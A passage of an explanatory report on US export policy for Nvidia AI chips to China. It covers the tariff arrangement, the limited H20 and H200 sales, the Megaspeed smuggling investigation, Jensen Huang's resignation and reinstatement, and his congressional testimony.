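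The share of sales that Trump had announced therefore became an import tax. The constitutional ban covers only taxes on exports, and a tariff is not a fee for a licence application, so the new form avoids the most obvious problems with the earlier 15% arrangement. A critic could still argue that the tariff is in effect an export tax, because the chips enter the country only to be re-exported. That argument is harder to win, since Section 232 gives the president wide powers over imports and the chips do cross the border.

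Nvidia, rather than its Chinese buyers, was bearing the cost of the 25% tariff. Nvidia (2026) told investors in its August quarterly report that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers and did not expect to.

Nvidia kept pressing for easier terms. Semafor reported on 13 November 2026 that Tim Teter, its general counsel, had invoked Trump while urging officials to loosen the conditions on the H200. This could put pressure on civil servants, but it doesn't show that Trump had authorised the request. The August filing still described both the American inspection and the full tariff, so Nvidia had not got rid of either by then.

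### What Nvidia actually sold

The approvals produced very few sales. Nvidia sold $50 million of H20 chips after approval, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the restriction began. The company later wrote that the Chinese government had restricted the licensed sales and left it unable to sell its H20 inventory.

In February 2026, the US government began granting licences to sell small quantities of H200s to specific Chinese customers. On 24 February, David Peters, the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

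Nvidia still had not sold an H200 to China when Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing in May, Semafor reported. Trump added Huang to the delegation at the last minute, which raised hopes of a deal to end the impasse. Nvidia had shipped some by August, but it described these shipments as a fraction of what its licences allowed. It also took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its financial year for H200 stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

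Nvidia reported that shipments to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026. That revenue was $89.0 billion, so the shipments were worth less than $890 million, though Nvidia has not given an exact figure. If their customs value was close to their sale price, the tariff on them came to less than about $220 million.

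Nvidia's latest results, for the quarter to 25 October 2026, show total revenue of $115.8 billion, about double the figure a year earlier. The company forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no revenue from data centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia may still sell some of these chips there, but it was evidently not counting on its H200 licences.

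### Why Beijing discouraged purchases

China's government also had reasons to reject the chips. In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials asked whether the H20 contained back doors or "kill switches", hidden features that would let someone spy on a chip or disable it remotely. Fortune (2025) traced the suspicion to American discussions of putting such features into chips to stop smuggling. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features. It later told investors that American legislative proposals had hurt its sales in China without becoming law, because they gave Beijing grounds to question the H20.

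Chinese officials also used Nvidia's compliance with American rules against it. China had approved Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on the condition that Nvidia treat Chinese customers fairly. On 15 September 2025 China's competition regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken this condition by offering them the weaker chips that American rules required.

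Beijing then went further and ordered companies to stop buying Nvidia products in order to push them towards Chinese suppliers, according to Digital Watch's *Trump allows Nvidia to sell chips to approved Chinese customers*. Nvidia also warned investors about proposed Chinese data-centre standards, which the chips it had weakened for export might fail. The standards would set how much computing a chip should deliver relative to its electricity use and memory speed.

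In its August 2026 report, Nvidia blamed American export controls for shutting it out of China, but also described how Beijing had restricted the H20 and H200 sales that Washington had licensed. Huang's access to Trump could help only with the American restrictions. Nvidia said it could not make a competitive data centre chip that both governments would approve for wide sale in China.

### Blackwell chips and remote access

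The dispute has since moved to Blackwell, the generation after the H200's. Trump said in August 2025 that he might allow a version with 30% to 50% less performance, but that November he said the most advanced chips were for the United States alone. But on 1 December 2026, two days before Huang's Senate testimony, Trump played down the Blackwell curbs and said "we have to let him get back to business" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*). This remark to the press did not give Nvidia permission to sell anything.

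Meanwhile the administration had tightened the controls on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule imposes some of the restrictions that the Remote Access Security Act would write into law.

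The rule could cost Nvidia more than the H200 approval has earned it. When a data centre in Malaysia buys Nvidia chips and rents them to a Chinese AI company, Nvidia makes a sale that Beijing's discouragement of imports may not affect. Without a licence, the data centre may buy fewer chips or look for other customers. The cost may not show in Nvidia's revenue for some time, because Nvidia could sell the chips elsewhere while demand exceeds supply. Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026) listed new American export rules among the uncertainties facing the company after its November results, which it presented when Huang was no longer chief executive.

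## How close is Huang to Trump, and what have investigators and Congress found?

Huang got to know Trump quickly. He visited the White House on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the inauguration. By June 2026 he was saying that the president "calls me in the middle of the night", according to Boak's *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (2026).

Under oath that December, Huang made the relationship sound more distant. He said that before the Megaspeed controversy became public in October 2026, he had spoken to Trump a handful of times over a year, generally by phone (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). He said he rarely texted the president and never emailed him. He also said he met Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about as often, and named the two men as his main contacts in the administration. Both descriptions may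 be accurate, since a handful of calls could easily include some in the middle of the night.

Those calls may have left little record. Other Nvidia employees usually attended Huang's meetings with Trump and Lutnick, but Huang generally went somewhere private to take Trump's calls. He also testified that he routinely deletes messages and could not recall whether he had deleted any he exchanged with either man. Federal law requires Lutnick to keep messages about official business, so investigators may still be able to get those from the government.

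### The council, the ballroom and the shares

Trump appointed Huang to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises the White House and has no say over export licences. The seat gives Huang a formal reason to talk to officials, though he seems to have been able to reach them without it. He also travelled to Beijing with Trump in May 2026.

Nvidia gave $25 million towards the ballroom Trump is building at the White House, about five times what the company reported spending on federal lobbying in 2025. Huang told the House investigators that the White House had asked for the money. He did not know who had made the request, but said it was not Trump and, as far as he knew, not Lutnick.

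Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, pointed out that the administration approved H200 sales to China a month after the gift. Huang said the two were unrelated, and Nvidia says the gift was independent of its business. The timing proves little, since Nvidia had been pressing for permission to sell there all year. The request itself is the more serious problem, because a company that needs export licences can't easily refuse the White House, even if nobody mentions the licences.

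Trump's accounts bought Nvidia shares in January 2026, the month BIS eased its policy on H200 licences. Trump's representatives say outside managers made the trades. Trump had already announced the H200 approval in December, so the managers would not have needed inside information to know about it. Even if Trump didn't choose the shares, he stood to gain if they rose. The criminal law that bars other federal officials from deciding matters in which they have a financial interest does not cover the president.

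### The Megaspeed investigation

US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Between June 2024 and February 2026 Megaspeed bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology, according to trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and as of November 2026 prosecutors had not charged it.

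The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed to check how it was using the chips. They also interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Department of Justice (2026) gave these dates in a joint statement with Commerce on 17 November 2026.

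In 2025 Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, phoned Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump appointee who runs BIS. Weeks later, the investigators were told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. A separate instruction barred them from naming Megaspeed in communications outside the department. Commerce has not said who gave the first instruction or whether either instruction affected the case. YAC News points out that the order of events does not show that Teter's call led to the first instruction.

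In August 2025 Teter told the agents by email that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. Companies often talk to Commerce agents about investigations that involve them, but these agents were alarmed that Teter had invoked their boss, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). They declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. Kessler told them to continue to follow the rules strictly in handling the case, according to a Commerce official cited in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some officials thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia had broken government procedure. The Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work and then took over the case.

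Commerce stopped its investigation, but the case went to the Justice Department, which can bring criminal charges, so some headlines are misleading when they suggest that Nvidia's lawyer got the investigation stopped. The officials who described the transfer said it was meant to protect the investigation from accusations of undue influence. It may still have delayed the case, because the agents who had worked on it for months had to stop. The two departments' joint statement doesn't mention Teter's contacts or the pause, only that Justice took the lead after the June visit.

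A BIS spokesman said the bureau does all its enforcement "strictly by the book". Nvidia said Teter had contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. But according to the Times, Teter's email asked for information about the investigation.

Summarizing Teter's sworn interview, the Republican chairmen of two House committees later said Nvidia had approached the US government after Alice Huang asked for information about Singapore's own investigation of Megaspeed (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel*, 2026). If that is right, Nvidia was making inquiries for a customer under investigation. The chairmen did not say whether that approach was the call to Kessler.

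It is also unclear when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The joint statement says Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Teter testified that he was sure Nvidia blocked sales in October 2025 but not whether it had done so earlier, according to Dominican Republic Post's *US lawmakers release transcript of talk with Nvidia's top lawyer Tim Teter* (2026). He said the October block followed an inspection in Malaysia during which Megaspeed was not open enough with Nvidia, and that Nvidia did not tell the US government about it. The same month, the New York Times reported that Commerce was investigating Megaspeed, according to *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025).

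If October is the right date, Nvidia may have kept selling to Megaspeed for months after investigators asked for its records. Both dates are hard to reconcile with trade records that run to February 2026. Megaspeed may have bought the later equipment from server makers, which build Nvidia's chips into their own machines.

### Huang's resignation and return

Megaspeed became a crisis for Nvidia in October 2026, when the New York Times reported on a relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, who had by then left the company. US officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Jensen Huang acknowledged the relationship but denied giving her any confidential or sensitive information, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026). Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation on 8 November,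 and he resigned four days later.

Huang's allies began lobbying for his return within hours, according to Financial Times reporting in Stanciuc's *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (2026). They included Travis Kalanick, a founder of Uber, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Gavin Baker and Brad Gerstner. One ally set up a 45-minute call between Huang and Vice President JD Vance. Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia in the meantime, took no part in the talks.

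Trump returned from a trip to China about a week after the resignation and asked Vance to speak to Huang. Vance then worked to get Nvidia's board an assurance that the administration did not see Huang as a national security threat, and a statement that he faced no criminal charges. Trump said he had consulted Todd Blanche, the attorney general, and Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, before recommending Huang's return, because he could not do it and then see somebody indicted.

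Huang's sworn account broadly matches this. He said Vance had made the offer in a phone call, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). Huang told the board that the administration was willing to reassure directors that he was not a security risk and had not broken the law. By 23 November he was chief executive again. Trump said the fall in Nvidia's share price had made the directors easier to convince.

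Telling the board what the government thought was arguably reasonable. Nvidia depends on export licences and sells to sensitive customers, so its directors needed to know whether officials would object to Huang. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on 30 November that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

But the department was still running a criminal inquiry into one of Nvidia's former customers, and Huang was an obvious potential witness. Even if prosecutors had no grounds to charge him in November, they could still find some later. Trump also had a reason to hope they would not, because he had given the assurances. He seems to have understood this, since he consulted Blanche to avoid the embarrassment of an indictment.

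After Huang returned, Nvidia told the US securities regulator on 4 December that its investigation into his actions had found "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting, and that it would delay its quarterly filing. By 7 December an investor had sued the board for reinstating him.

### Huang's House interview

For a year, Elizabeth Warren had wanted Huang to testify. After he met senators privately in December 2025, she said he should appear "publicly and under oath" (The National, 2025). She invited Nvidia to a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, but the company declined (Nvidia, 2026).

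On 1 December 2026 members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House committee on China questioned Huang under oath, behind closed doors, for nearly 12 hours. The chairmen, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, published the 253-page transcript three days later. They accused him of "willful blindness" to his role in national security. They counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

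Huang did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much money it had made from them, what checks it had carried out or why it had stopped selling. These gaps matter more than the count, which is a poor measure of honesty because a witness under oath is right not to guess. Megaspeed accounted for a small share of Nvidia's sales, so a chief executive might not know these things offhand. But Huang had 27 days to prepare, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee complains in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), and he knew that Megaspeed would come up.

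In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men tied to Super Micro with smuggling. Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks then asked Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled officials into granting licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

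In the House interview, Huang said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny that it happens. The committee announced this under a heading that he "finally admits" diversion exists, which slightly overstates what he said. But when members repeatedly asked whether he stood by his earlier statement, he would not answer and pointed instead to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures.

Huang defended Nvidia by saying that it follows the export rules and requires its customers to do the same, but cannot control everything that happens afterwards. Other companies assemble the chips into computers, which go to data centres and cloud providers, and he said there were "too many points of leakages". He said Nvidia's site visits to Megaspeed had found no evidence of smuggling. He also testified that Teter was responsible for export compliance, checks on customers and dealing with the government.

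The two committees' claims about the security of Huang's devices also went beyond the testimony. On the night of the interview, the Foreign Affairs Committee said that Alice Huang had had "unmonitored access" to his phone and computer at least once. Three days later it said only that she could have had access. Huang had first said he did not believe she had had such access. When members pressed him, he said he believed he had once fallen asleep in a room with her and his devices, in Shanghai in 2024, which shows that she had an opportunity to use them but not that she did.

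An opportunity is still a security concern, and Huang's other answers did little to ease it. He could not recall whether he held an active US security clearance or had reported the relationship to the government. He said he had not known that Chinese intelligence was interested in Nvidia's technology, although the FBI had issued public warnings about Chinese spying.

Meeks wanted to know whether the relationship had affected Huang's lobbying. Huang acknowledged direct contact with senior Chinese officials, but said they had never asked him to oppose tighter controls or to lobby Trump for H200 or Blackwell sales. He said Alice Huang had not asked either, and that the two of them had not discussed his conversations with Trump. He had spoken to Trump after the committee asked him to appear, but testified that they had not discussed his testimony. No published evidence contradicts these denials.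 Nvidia's commercial interests are also enough to explain why he wanted to sell chips to China.

### Teter's interview

Teter answered questions under oath the next day, and the chairmen published the transcript on 7 December. He said that Nvidia had taken on Megaspeed as a customer in 2023 after its checks "did not find any red flags". Mast and Moolenaar asked whether Megaspeed's lack of revenue and its ownership by a shell company should have looked suspicious. Teter said he still did not think he knew of any diversion, and compared tracing Nvidia's chips to asking Dell where all its laptops are. The comparison is too favourable to Nvidia, because few customers buy billions of dollars' worth of laptops.

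Teter and Huang gave slightly different accounts of the block on Megaspeed. Teter said he had told Huang that Nvidia would block the company "right away". Huang had testified that he learned of the "no sell" listing only afterwards and didn't know the reason. They may have meant different blocks, in June and October, or remembered the same one differently.

Teter also discussed a meeting between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang during Trump's 2026 trip to China, according to *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026). US investigators had interviewed Alice Huang about suspected smuggling the year before. When lawmakers asked about Jensen Huang taking personal devices to China, Teter said, "I don't know what Jensen was thinking".

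Nvidia almost certainly never paid the government 15% of its H20 revenue. In the interview, Teter testified that it had paid nothing, because no statute or regulation required the payment and the law forbids both licence fees and export taxes. Nvidia was therefore willing to refuse the president when the law was on its side. Teter also said that Trump had asked what would happen if he imposed a fee of 5%, 10%, 15% or 25%, and that Huang had explained the commercial effects, whereas Trump had described the exchange as haggling.

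The White House had sent Teter's lawyers a letter with an instruction about executive privilege, the president's power to keep some communications within the executive branch confidential. Teter had not read it and said it had not limited his answers. He knew of no authority the White House had to instruct him, and it is hard to see what that authority would be, since he works for a private company.

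### The Senate hearing

Huang's public hearing before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December covered many of the same topics. He confirmed the $25 million gift and said he did not believe Alice Huang was a Chinese spy. Senators of both parties questioned him harshly.

Trump defended Huang the next day. Based largely on the hearing, he said he had seen nothing criminal in the testimony. He also argued that the country had to protect its brilliant people "to a certain extent", but said Huang perhaps deserved the rough treatment.

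CBS News had already reported that Lutnick and a senior Commerce official repeatedly blocked scrutiny of foreign companies suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. Lutnick called the report "fake news". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, called for Lutnick's impeachment on the day of the Senate hearing. Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, and the committee has authorized its chairman to subpoena him if he does not appear.
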